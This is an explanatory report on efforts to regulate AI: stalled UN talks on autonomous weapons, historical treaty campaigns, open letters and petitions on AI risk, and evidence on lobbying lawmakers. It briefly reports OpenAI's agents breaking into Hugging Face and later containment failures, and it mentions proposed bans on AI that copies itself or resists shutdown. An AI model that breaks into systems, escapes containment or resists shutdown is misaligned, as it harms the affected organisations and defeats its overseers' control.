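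Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the same consensus-based convention that disappointed the landmine campaigners. India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly blocked negotiations there, according to Human Rights Watch. After a review conference failed in 2021, the campaign against these weapons accused the four countries of holding the majority hostage, in a statement published by UNA-UK.

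Campaigners then took the subject to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2023, 164 states backed its first resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The vote was 166 to 3 in 2024, and in October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Support in the Assembly is broad but has not grown, and its resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate.

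Guterres had set the end of 2026 as the deadline for a treaty. In September, Human Rights Watch judged that the convention's expert group had agreed on enough text to begin negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The conference ended after 4 a.m. on November 21.

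Press reports said the talks had been extended until 2028, and AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quoted campaigners who called the outcome "watered-down." In one small advance, experts now have two years to "elaborate" an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Previously, they had worked only on the elements it might contain. But they can't decide anything without Russia and the United States.

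In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated governments to take the issue to another assembly. Canada rescued the landmine ban that way, but nobody has yet done the same for killer robots, and no government has announced a date for signing a treaty, as Lloyd Axworthy did for landmines. Militaries also value these weapons much more than they valued antipersonnel mines, especially since the war in Ukraine. A treaty among willing countries might mainly bind those that do not make the weapons.

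The United States is not hostile to the principle, since it announced the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI the day before the Geneva conference ended. It accepted something in private talks with its main rival that was close to what it would not accept as binding law among 128 states.

### What the cases have in common

| Campaign | Harm people could point to | Governments that led | How states decided | Major powers left out |
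|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1945–46 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | United States | Subject to a Soviet veto | No agreement |
| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout in milk and teeth | The three nuclear powers | Talks among the three | France, China |
| Landmines, 1997 | Maimed civilians | Canada, Norway, Austria | Two-thirds vote | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Criminal court, 1998 | Bosnia and Rwanda | About 60 like-minded states | Vote | United States, Russia, China, India |
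| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Survivors' testimony | Austria, Mexico, others | Vote | Every nuclear-armed state |
| Killer robots, since 2013 | Drone strikes, but few confirmed cases | Austria, Brazil, others | Consensus | No treaty yet |

Every treaty in the table addressed a harm that ordinary people could understand, and had a government willing to put its own effort into the negotiations. The demands were usually simple too, such as "stop testing" or "ban mines", whereas people who want an AI agency still disagree about the best design for one.

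Campaigners who warn about superintelligence also can't bring survivors to a conference, because the harm they fear has not happened and might leave no survivors. They can bring victims of existing AI, such as families who blame chatbots for a suicide, but that testimony supports rules on products more directly than it supports inspections of frontier laboratories.

The voting rule is the hardest condition to carry over to AI. Willing states could vote to create a scientific body, a testing network or a certifying organization, and the International Criminal Court shows that such a body can have real powers over its members. But that vote would probably leave out the United States and perhaps China, and any limit on frontier development needs both. The nuclear test ban is a better precedent for such a limit, because public pressure influenced the leaders of the strongest states. The resulting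 treaty was narrower than campaigners wanted, and it followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev.

### Telling campaigns and crises apart

The treaties above are well known partly because they succeeded, and few people remember the campaigns that ended without a treaty, so these examples are a biased sample of what campaigns achieve. After Hiroshima, Cousins also argued for a world government, and that cause failed. Charli Carpenter's *"Lost" Causes* (2014) shows that the selection begins even earlier, because influential organizations choose which problems to adopt and leave many others without a campaign.

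Suppose 10 campaigns won treaties, all with a friendly government, and another 40 campaigns failed. If 10 of the failed campaigns also had a friendly government, half of the campaigns that had one succeeded. If 35 of them did, the success rate was only 10 in 45, or 22 percent. Researchers who study only the 10 successful campaigns cannot tell which is true. They would need a list of campaigns drawn up when the campaigns began, so that it includes the ones that later failed.

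They would also need to look at the order of events. The 1958 moratorium came four years before the Cuban crisis, so the crisis cannot explain it. That makes the moratorium better evidence of the campaign's influence than the 1963 treaty. Private records such as Dulles's warning also help, because officials have less reason to flatter protesters in private.

Statistical studies can add to this evidence, but they need careful interpretation because protest itself responds to politics. Knopf's *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) compared American decisions during the Cold War and found that protest contributed significantly to the government's willingness to seek strategic arms talks, even after allowing for other influences. Heaney compared protests with party platforms and found results consistent with the Democratic Party responding to antinuclear protest while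 protest responded to the Republican Party. If people protest when a government is unusually hawkish, its policy may soften later even without the protests.

The two nuclear safety conventions that followed Chernobyl had no long public campaign behind them, and the Soviet Union and the United States both signed. The treaty banning nuclear weapons followed a long campaign but no sudden crisis, and no nuclear power has joined it. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that crises do more than campaigns to bring powerful states into an agreement. A campaign may still determine which proposal is ready when a crisis comes.

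AI offers a chance to test this as it happens. Every government learned of the Hugging Face break-in at about the same time in July 2026, but campaigners had been active in only some countries. Researchers could compare otherwise similar countries to see whether those with earlier campaigns were more likely to sign the Call or the Paris Declaration, or to propose laws of their own. They should record now what each campaign is asking for and which officials it has met, because after another incident people may wrongly remember having supported its proposals all along.

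## Open letters and petitions on AI

Most public campaigning on AI has consisted of collecting signatures. Open letters and petitions are both texts with names under them, but officials learn different things from them. An open letter relies on its signers' standing. A minister who cannot judge whether an AI might escape human control can at least see that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, is worried about it. A petition shows politicians how many people care. The labels are not always used this way, however. Linus Pauling called his appeal against nuclear testing a petition, although it relied on the standing of the scientists who signed it.

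### What gives a signature weight

A signature is evidence for a warning only if the signer would have been less likely to sign a false one. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is serious. She believes an expert would have a 60 percent chance of signing a warning if the danger were serious and a 20 percent chance if it were not. If the expert signs, her estimate should rise to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.16), or 43 percent. If signing has no downside and brings publicity, the expert might have a 50 percent chance of signing a false warning, and her estimate should rise only to 23 percent.

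A signature means more when signing is risky, as when employees criticize their own company. Signatures from unlikely allies also mean more, because their usual politics can't explain why they agree. Officials should also remember that organizers publish the names of people who signed, but not of those who refused.

A letter or petition also needs a demand specific enough that people can later tell whether it was met, and it has to reach someone who can act on it. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms, but it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

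### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write common safety rules. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the launch, and the institute now counts 31,810 signatures.

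Early versions of the letter's list of signatories included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, neither of whom had signed. The letter also cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who objected that talk of future digital minds distracted from harms that companies were already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested that objection in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms.

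No laboratory paused in response to the letter, and Elon Musk, who signed it, had founded a new AI company, xAI, the month it was published. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) credits it with starting a global debate, which is what many signers wanted. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signers in 2023 and found that many had not expected a pause.

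Some of the signers' smaller requests had more success. They had asked governments to track large amounts of computing power, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Twelve members of the European Parliament wrote that they shared some of the signers' concerns, and the EU later added rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act. Officials had other reasons for both measures, so the letter was at most partly responsible for them.

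The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. The statement is a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of business leaders and academics signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). They included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The center confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which also notes that no leader of Meta signed.

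The sentence contains no demand. Some critics suspected the company heads of marketing, because a warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. Senior officials still repeated the warning. Within two weeks, António Guterres referred to it at the press conference where he welcomed the idea of an AI agency like the IAEA. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament and proposed a panel for AI similar to the one on climate change. When governments met at Bletchley Park in November, their declaration acknowledged possible "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction.

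In October 2023, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts published a more detailed text asking companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist who signed it, told TIME that he preferred its cautiously optimistic tone to the alarm of earlier letters. No leading company is publicly known to have reached the one-third target.

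### The statements of 2025

CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (September 2025) calls on governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines," with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. A red line is a specific prohibition on a use of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, or on an AI behavior, such as copying itself without permission. The campaign began with more than 200 prominent signers and now lists more than 300, along with more than 90 organizations.

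The most telling signatures come from companies that would have to follow the red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, both signed, as did the Chinese developer Z.ai as an organization. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The article also notes that the statement does not specify where the lines should be, and predicts that American opposition will keep it from changing much.

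The organizers reply that scientists and diplomats should draw the lines together. They suggest enforcement through a treaty, national regulators, and a technical body modeled on organizations like the IAEA. In their first six months, they held six workshops in five countries and spoke with diplomats from more than twenty. Participants at every workshop agreed on the same six areas of unacceptable risk, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. This is useful preparation for a treaty, although people who attend a workshop on red lines are probably more willing than most to support them.

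The organizers hoped the UN's July 2026 dialogue would produce a list of red lines, but its co-chairs' summary did not contain one. By early December, no states had begun negotiating a red-lines agreement. Governments have come closest with the Finland–Norway call, whose signers want states to meet when AI crosses a capability threshold.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stricter demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. The statement's page showed 71,390 signatures in late July 2026, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected. About a week later, another of the institute's pages showed 134,015. Neither total counts experts separately.

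Its early signers came from across political lines. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* lists the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. No head of an AI company had signed in the first weeks, possibly out of company loyalty.

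The signers did not all interpret the statement the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told reporters that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Andrea Miotti cites it as support for an international ban. The statement does not specify which governments should act, or who would judge whether scientists agree and the public approves. Scher and colleagues cite it in their draft treaty, which supplies much of the missing detail.

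### The letters of 2026

The page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) shows 42 signatory organizations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. ControlAI and PauseAI also signed. Unions and churches can reach large numbers of voters, which scientists cannot, though union leaders' endorsement does not prove that their members agree.

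Ekō invites the public to sign the same text. According to Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), the declaration would prohibit superintelligence on almost the same two conditions as the 2025 statement, require off-switches, and ban AI designed to copy itself or resist shutdown. It calls for independent oversight instead of industry self-regulation, but none of its seven principles on keeping humans in charge mentions an international body.

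Employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers, including Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) reported 1,386 in early October.

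Signing was probably riskier for some employees than for others. Anthropic publicly welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The request was moderate. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had talked to wanted the option of slowing down later with outside support, not a pause. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed, said the letter helped create "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. Each company fears slowing down alone, so it matters that employees can see how many people at rival companies share their concern.

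The idea then spread quickly. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." He connected this to the break-in, which had made OpenAI pause its training, so the incident probably influenced him more than the letter. In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) used the phrase "pace the frontier" and asked laboratories to agree on a framework that third parties could verify. Amodei also called for slower progress that month.

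The US government has not backed the international effort the employees wanted, but it may have removed one obstacle. Amodei had warned that companies could break competition law by agreeing to slow down, and four already face a lawsuit over such an agreement. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that the White House accord may in effect give the companies the permission they needed, because it provides for regular meetings.

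The October 13 letter comes closest to asking for an agency. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 expert signers from 34 countries, among them Hinton, Bengio and Russell. They made three demands:

- Organizations that build, use or test AI capable of cyberattacks should keep it "air-gapped" by default, meaning physically or logically cut off from outside networks.
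- Governments and experts should help establish an international body to set standards for safer ways of connecting such systems, and to record failures of containment.
- Companies must report those failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

A company could begin air-gapping without waiting for a treaty. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the signers also conceded that better cybersecurity could have prevented some of the summer's incidents. LeCun, who blames the incidents on poor engineering, did not sign.

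The Paris Declaration, signed four weeks later, partly met the scientists' demand for incident reporting, though diplomats may well have agreed on that without them. Another apparent success can't be credited to the letter. On October 11, two days before the letter appeared, the Trump administration stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, according to Report.

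### The petitions of 2026

Petitions multiplied after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* had 29,455 signatures by late October. It asks Congress for binding safety legislation and is addressed to Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune, and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Cruz and Thune can influence whether a bill gets a hearing or a vote, but they will lose those posts in January, when Democrats take over the Senate. Care2's page gives no plan for delivering the signatures and does not show how many signers live in any senator's state.

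Resistbot, a service that sends Americans' messages to their officials, hosts much smaller petitions. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, which asks senators to co-sponsor Bernie Sanders's bill and push for a worldwide ban, had 645 signers in mid-September. If each signature went to the signer's two senators, that would average about 13 per senator. *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It's Too Late*, which asks Congress for independent tests and limits on self-improving AI, had 1,394 signers a month later.

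Resistbot's *POTUS must care for humanity and halt AI superhuman intelligence development* had 133 signers in early October. The petition undermines its own goal by asking governors and state legislatures to demand an international halt, which they have no power to negotiate. It also wrongly places Altman at Anthropic and insults the president, which is unlikely to win over Republican governors.

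The petition with the largest potential audience is Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, which more than 60 online video creators launched on October 3. Signers call for "a global slowdown through international agreements," and the campaign wants an AI watchdog like the IAEA. The creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined, but Diario TI warns that this figure does not represent unique people or signatures. The Center for AI Safety supports the campaign and has separately sponsored videos by some of the creators. It promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the fall, but had not yet done so when Diario TI checked on October 6.

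Team Human has one practical advantage over Care2. It asks for a postal code so it can send each American's signature to the right member of Congress. No public evidence yet connects any of these petitions to a vote or a change of position. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders relied on researchers' warnings and opinion polls when he called AI a national emergency on December 2. The article mentions no petition.

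### What research says

Most research on petitions concerns subjects other than AI. Scott Hale, Helen Margetts and Taha Yasseri tracked more than 8,000 petitions on the British prime minister's website and found in 2013 that 94 percent received fewer than 500 signatures. The number of signatures on the first day helped to predict the final total.

The British government responds to any petition to Parliament with 10,000 signatures, and a committee considers a debate at 100,000. Jack Blumenau found in 2021 that members of Parliament were more likely to take part in a debate on a petition if more of their constituents had signed it. This finding favors collecting signers' postal codes, as Team Human does, over counting only a worldwide total. The US Congress has no similar threshold, so nobody is required to respond to Care2's 29,000 signatures.

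Size does not guarantee success either. In 2019, more than six million people petitioned the British government to cancel Brexit, and it refused. In 2013, only about 114,000 people petitioned the White House to let them unlock their mobile phones, but President Obama's staff agreed, and Congress passed a law the next year. That request was narrow and few voters opposed it, whereas a limit on frontier AI would be a far bigger concession.

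Petitions can matter even when officials ignore them. For years in the 1830s and 1840s, the US House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. Daniel Carpenter and Colin Moore found in 2014 that women who canvassed collected more signatures than men did, and that many later became leaders in other reform movements. An AI petition may likewise help a campaign find volunteers if someone contacts the signers afterward.

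Experiments on how expert statements affect the public are better than those on how they affect politicians. Bojana Večkalov and colleagues told people in 27 countries that almost all climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming. This corrected people's beliefs about scientists' views and slightly increased their worry, but did not increase their support for public action. But in the Czech Republic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found in 2022 that telling people how many doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccination by about four percentage points. People can get vaccinated on their own, whereas AI policy depends on governments.

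A statement can also damage the reputation of the experts who make it. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In an experiment by Floyd Zhang, reading about the endorsement made Trump supporters trust the journal much less but changed few people's views of the candidates. AI scientists who want support from both parties have reason to keep their letters separate from election campaigns.

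Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on officials. They told a random group of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the reminders. The letters were cheap and the mayors could order them on their own, so the result is more relevant to air-gapping than to an international agency, which many governments must create together.

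### Whether vague wording buys signatures

Critics say that organizers attract prominent signatories by asking for very little, and the AI letters partly support this criticism. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares the pause letter, the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement. The heads of the leading AI companies supported the extinction statement, which asks for no restrictions, but almost none of them supported the other two. The comparison is imperfect because the letters also differed in timing and subject, and their organizers approached different people.

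Vague wording also has advantages. Von der Leyen could read the extinction statement aloud in a few seconds and combine it with a proposal of her own, which would have been much harder with a detailed treaty. But because the statement contained no specific demands, she could quote it without committing to any limit on AI.

A precise demand is not enough if powerful states oppose it. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 34,378 signatures for an earlier open letter against autonomous weapons, more than for the pause letter. The earlier letter called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, but there is still no treaty.

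The pause letter's demand was the easiest to check, and the companies ignored it for more than three years. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay was much shorter than the signers had wanted, it applied to only one company, and no outside body had to verify it.

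## Writing to lawmakers and briefing them

Campaigners who want limits on AI ask supporters to write to their own representatives, because representatives often reply and have a reason to pay attention to people who can vote in the next election. Someone who signs a petition, by contrast, may never learn whether an official saw it. Some campaigners also brief politicians in person.

### What happens to a letter

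In Britain, a caseworker or assistant usually reads an MP's mail first. MPs often have only two to five staff, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by Leticia García Martínez, who leads the campaign group ControlAI's work with British politicians. In PoliticsHome's *I use artificial intelligence as an MP and I'm not apologising*, the MP for Northampton South describes getting more than 500 emails a week.

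MPs' staff treat requests for help with a personal problem, such as housing, as casework. A letter about an AI treaty would count as policy mail, along with the identical emails that campaign groups organize. PoliticsHome reports that policy mail tends to fill more of the inbox but usually takes less work than casework. It also reports a test in which only 46 percent of MPs gave a substantive reply to a policy email.

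The House of Commons Library's *A guide to casework* explains that an MP who wants to do more than reply to a constituent can speak to officials, write to a minister or raise the matter in Parliament. *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* (Watts, 2026) reports that MPs and peers sent the government 181,927 letters in 2025, almost 500 a day, and that many of these began with members of the public. Civil servants draft the answers and ministers sign them. A voter whose MP writes to a minister may receive a written statement of the government's position, though it may only repeat what the minister has already said in public.

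Lawmakers' offices give more weight to messages that took more effort, for the same reason that a signature on an open letter means more when signing is risky. A visit may take a day and a personal letter an hour, but a form email takes about two minutes. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* explains that campaign groups can now produce ten thousand emails for about the price of a hundred, and that legislators' staff have had to find new ways to interpret the mail they receive.

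The Congressional Management Foundation, which studies how the US Congress works, asked senior congressional staff what influences their bosses. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence on writing to lawmakers, staff ranked visits from constituents first, followed by personal messages, lobbyists, and form messages. They rated phone calls slightly below letters and emails. Most said that even form messages had some influence, but staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to voters.

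Vonnie Sandlan, who runs the office of the Labour MP Graeme Downie, told the *Guardian* that her team has stopped answering "click to write to your MP" campaigns so it can concentrate on individual letters, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*.

Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) reports that a caseworker for another Labour MP said half of her office's emails involve AI in some form. A chatbot can write a different letter for every sender in seconds, so a distinctive letter is now weaker evidence that the sender cares. This probably makes visits more valuable.

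The messages lawmakers receive are also a poor guide to what their districts think. The British charity mySociety runs WriteToThem, a website for contacting politicians. mySociety's *New report* (2025) found that campaign messages sent through the site come mostly from less deprived areas, while requests for help come more evenly from all areas.

### Experiments with letters and calls

To test whether contacting legislators influences them, a few researchers have worked with real campaigns and chosen at random which legislators the campaigns would contact. Researchers can't learn much by comparing legislators who get a lot of mail with those who get little, because people may prefer to write to politicians who already agree with them.

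Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran the first of these experiments in New Hampshire and published it in 2009. Constituents emailed randomly chosen state legislators to ask them to support smoke-free workplace bills. The emails raised support in critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, Bergan writes in Hoptown Chronicle's *Contacting your legislator?* The average legislator got about three emails. An effect that large from so few emails is less surprising given that a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and may hear from almost none of them about a typical bill.

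In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) tested the effect of voters' phone calls to legislators in Michigan, where a coalition wanted a law requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. They grouped legislators by party, past votes and similar traits, then randomly assigned them to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned voters, briefly described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. The calls raised the probability that a legislator voted for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

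Legislators who got 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those who got 22. If AI campaigns work the same way, organizers would do better to recruit a few callers in every district than hundreds in the districts where they already have supporters.

In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. A later reanalysis estimated an effect nearly twice as large, on the theory that legislators had shared the results with colleagues, but Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, reported that a coding error had made some of the reanalysis's results incorrect. The original experiment suggests that campaigners could influence legislators by commissioning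 polls of their districts, although legislators whose voters oppose an AI agency would learn that too.

Lobbyists have done less well. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three real lobbyists in two states. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed randomly chosen legislators in their offices on some of 16 bills. A staff member from the legislature's veterans' caucus gave other legislators the same information. Legislators publicly backed 16.3 percent of the bills when nobody briefed them, 13.5 percent after the campaigner's briefings and 26.7 percent after the staff member's.

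Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust their own staff more than outsiders. The evidence is weaker than the raw percentages suggest, because the staff member happened to brief legislators on more of the popular bills. Adjusting for this reduced the staff member's advantage over no briefing to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. An earlier experiment with the same staff member found an effect of about 5 points, which makes the conclusion more believable.

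In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators a research summary or forecast and asked them to support education funding on Twitter. No more than 3.4 percent of any group did so, and in the last experiment nobody did. With so few tweets, the researchers could have detected only a large effect. The lobbyists also contacted legislators only once or twice, about proposals that others had already written. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbying may matter more earlier, when officials decide what goes into a bill.

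A British experiment dealt with a much more heated subject, Brexit. In 2019, the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum, emailed a random selection of supporters whose MPs had not backed one and asked them to write to their MPs. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, reports that 3.4 percent of those who got the email wrote through the campaign's website, compared with 0.1 percent of those who did not. The campaign generated 3,344 extra emails to 346 MPs, or about ten each. The experiment measured whether supporters wrote, not whether MPs changed their votes. Britain left the EU without a second referendum.

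### From a state bill to a treaty

The American experiments took place in state legislatures, on subjects such as smoking, bullying and college funding, which legislators could settle themselves by voting. No legislature can found an international agency by itself, and it usually has no treaty to vote on until its government has negotiated one.

In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) warns that calls would probably have less effect on a well-publicized issue that divides the parties. In 2024, few British politicians had a fixed view on superintelligence, so a few letters might have swayed them. That is less likely now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and the prime minister has tied the success of a summit to AI standards.

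The experiments do show that legislators notice constituent contact on subjects they rarely hear about. Campaigners can use that attention to get a question asked in Parliament, a hearing held or an amendment proposed, all of which can happen long before anyone negotiates a treaty.

*Writing Your Representatives* tries to extend the results to Congress. Assuming smaller effects than the experiments found, and scaling up for the size of the country, it estimates that changing the outcome of a vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The estimate is very rough, and the paper gives a plausible range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million.

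People in the United States and Britain have sent lawmakers more than 160,000 messages about superintelligence through ControlAI's website, according to ControlAI (2026). If all of them had gone to Congress about a single bill, then by the estimate they would have had a 7 or 8 percent chance of changing the result. But when *Writing Your Representatives* appeared, ControlAI's form letter was about the risk of extinction in general and did not mention any bill, so a legislator who agreed with it would still not have known how to vote.

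### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI relies mainly on meetings, in which its staff explain the danger of superintelligence to one politician at a time and then ask them to sign a public statement. By May 5, 2026, 125 British politicians had signed. Effective Altruism Forum contributor lgonza and a co-writer compared this record with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and cheapest they had found.

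Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff. ControlAI supplied some of the figures and had the chance to comment on a draft. The writers disclose all this and invite criticism, but their post recommends giving ControlAI more money.

About three full-time staff handled ControlAI's British campaign, which involved more than 160 meetings in 16 months. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a briefing. At that rate, 160 first briefings would have produced 78 signatures, so many of the 125 signers must have joined another way, for example by email. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the argument than those who decline, so ControlAI can't expect half of the remaining MPs to sign.

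The period also makes progress look slightly faster than it may have been. lgonza and the co-writer count from December 2024, but García Martínez writes that briefings began in September 2024, which would make it 20 months. She describes slow progress to the first ten supporters, steady growth to 40 or 50, and then faster growth as supporters introduced their colleagues. That faster growth is not clear from the signature counts alone. ControlAI passed 100 signers around December 2025 and had 125 in May, so it was adding about five a month, fewer than in the previous year.

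Of the 125 signers, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which do not control foreign policy. The other 93 are divided almost equally between the House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. That leaves about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7 percent of the chamber that can bring down a government. Counting only MPs changes the comparison:

| Campaign | Signers | Time | Main method | What they backed |
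|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | Briefings | Binding rules for the most powerful AI |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Public pressure and local referendums | A referendum on the EU |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | Pressure from constituents | A climate and nature bill |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Letters from constituents | A climate change law |

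The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast as ControlAI, but it had large advantages. Polls already showed majority support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament, on a subject most politicians had never considered. Staffers warned García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction," but more than a hundred politicians have now signed.

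The statement they signed is milder than ControlAI's own position. It says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks Britain to deliver promised regulation of the most powerful systems. It does not call for a ban, a treaty or an international agency, so a signer could support it and still oppose the worldwide prohibition that ControlAI wants.

British supporters sent MPs more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and a co-writer credit directly with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced roughly one signature for every two politicians briefed who had not already agreed to sign. The email figure may be too low, because García Martínez thinks letters from constituents also made MPs more willing to meet. Nobody has compared MPs who received the emails with similar MPs who did not.

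### Letters that preceded a law

The Big Ask was a much larger letter-writing campaign. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead, to demand a law committing Britain to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, 64 percent of the Commons, signed an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that the House hardly ever debates. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

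Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues cite research that gives the letters a pivotal role. But the campaign also had more than 100 organizations behind it, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, backed a climate bill too, which put competitive pressure on the Labour government. The law was the first of its kind in the world, but Parliament could pass it without any other country's agreement. The closest equivalent for AI would be a British law on frontier models, and an international agency would still need years of diplomacy after that.

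### What companies do

Companies have met ministers far more often than ControlAI has. Using official records from late 2024 through the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-writer counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its supporters. ControlAI had about one. The technology department, which leads on AI, held nearly nine meetings with industry for every one with anybody else. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings there, more than all non-industry groups combined.

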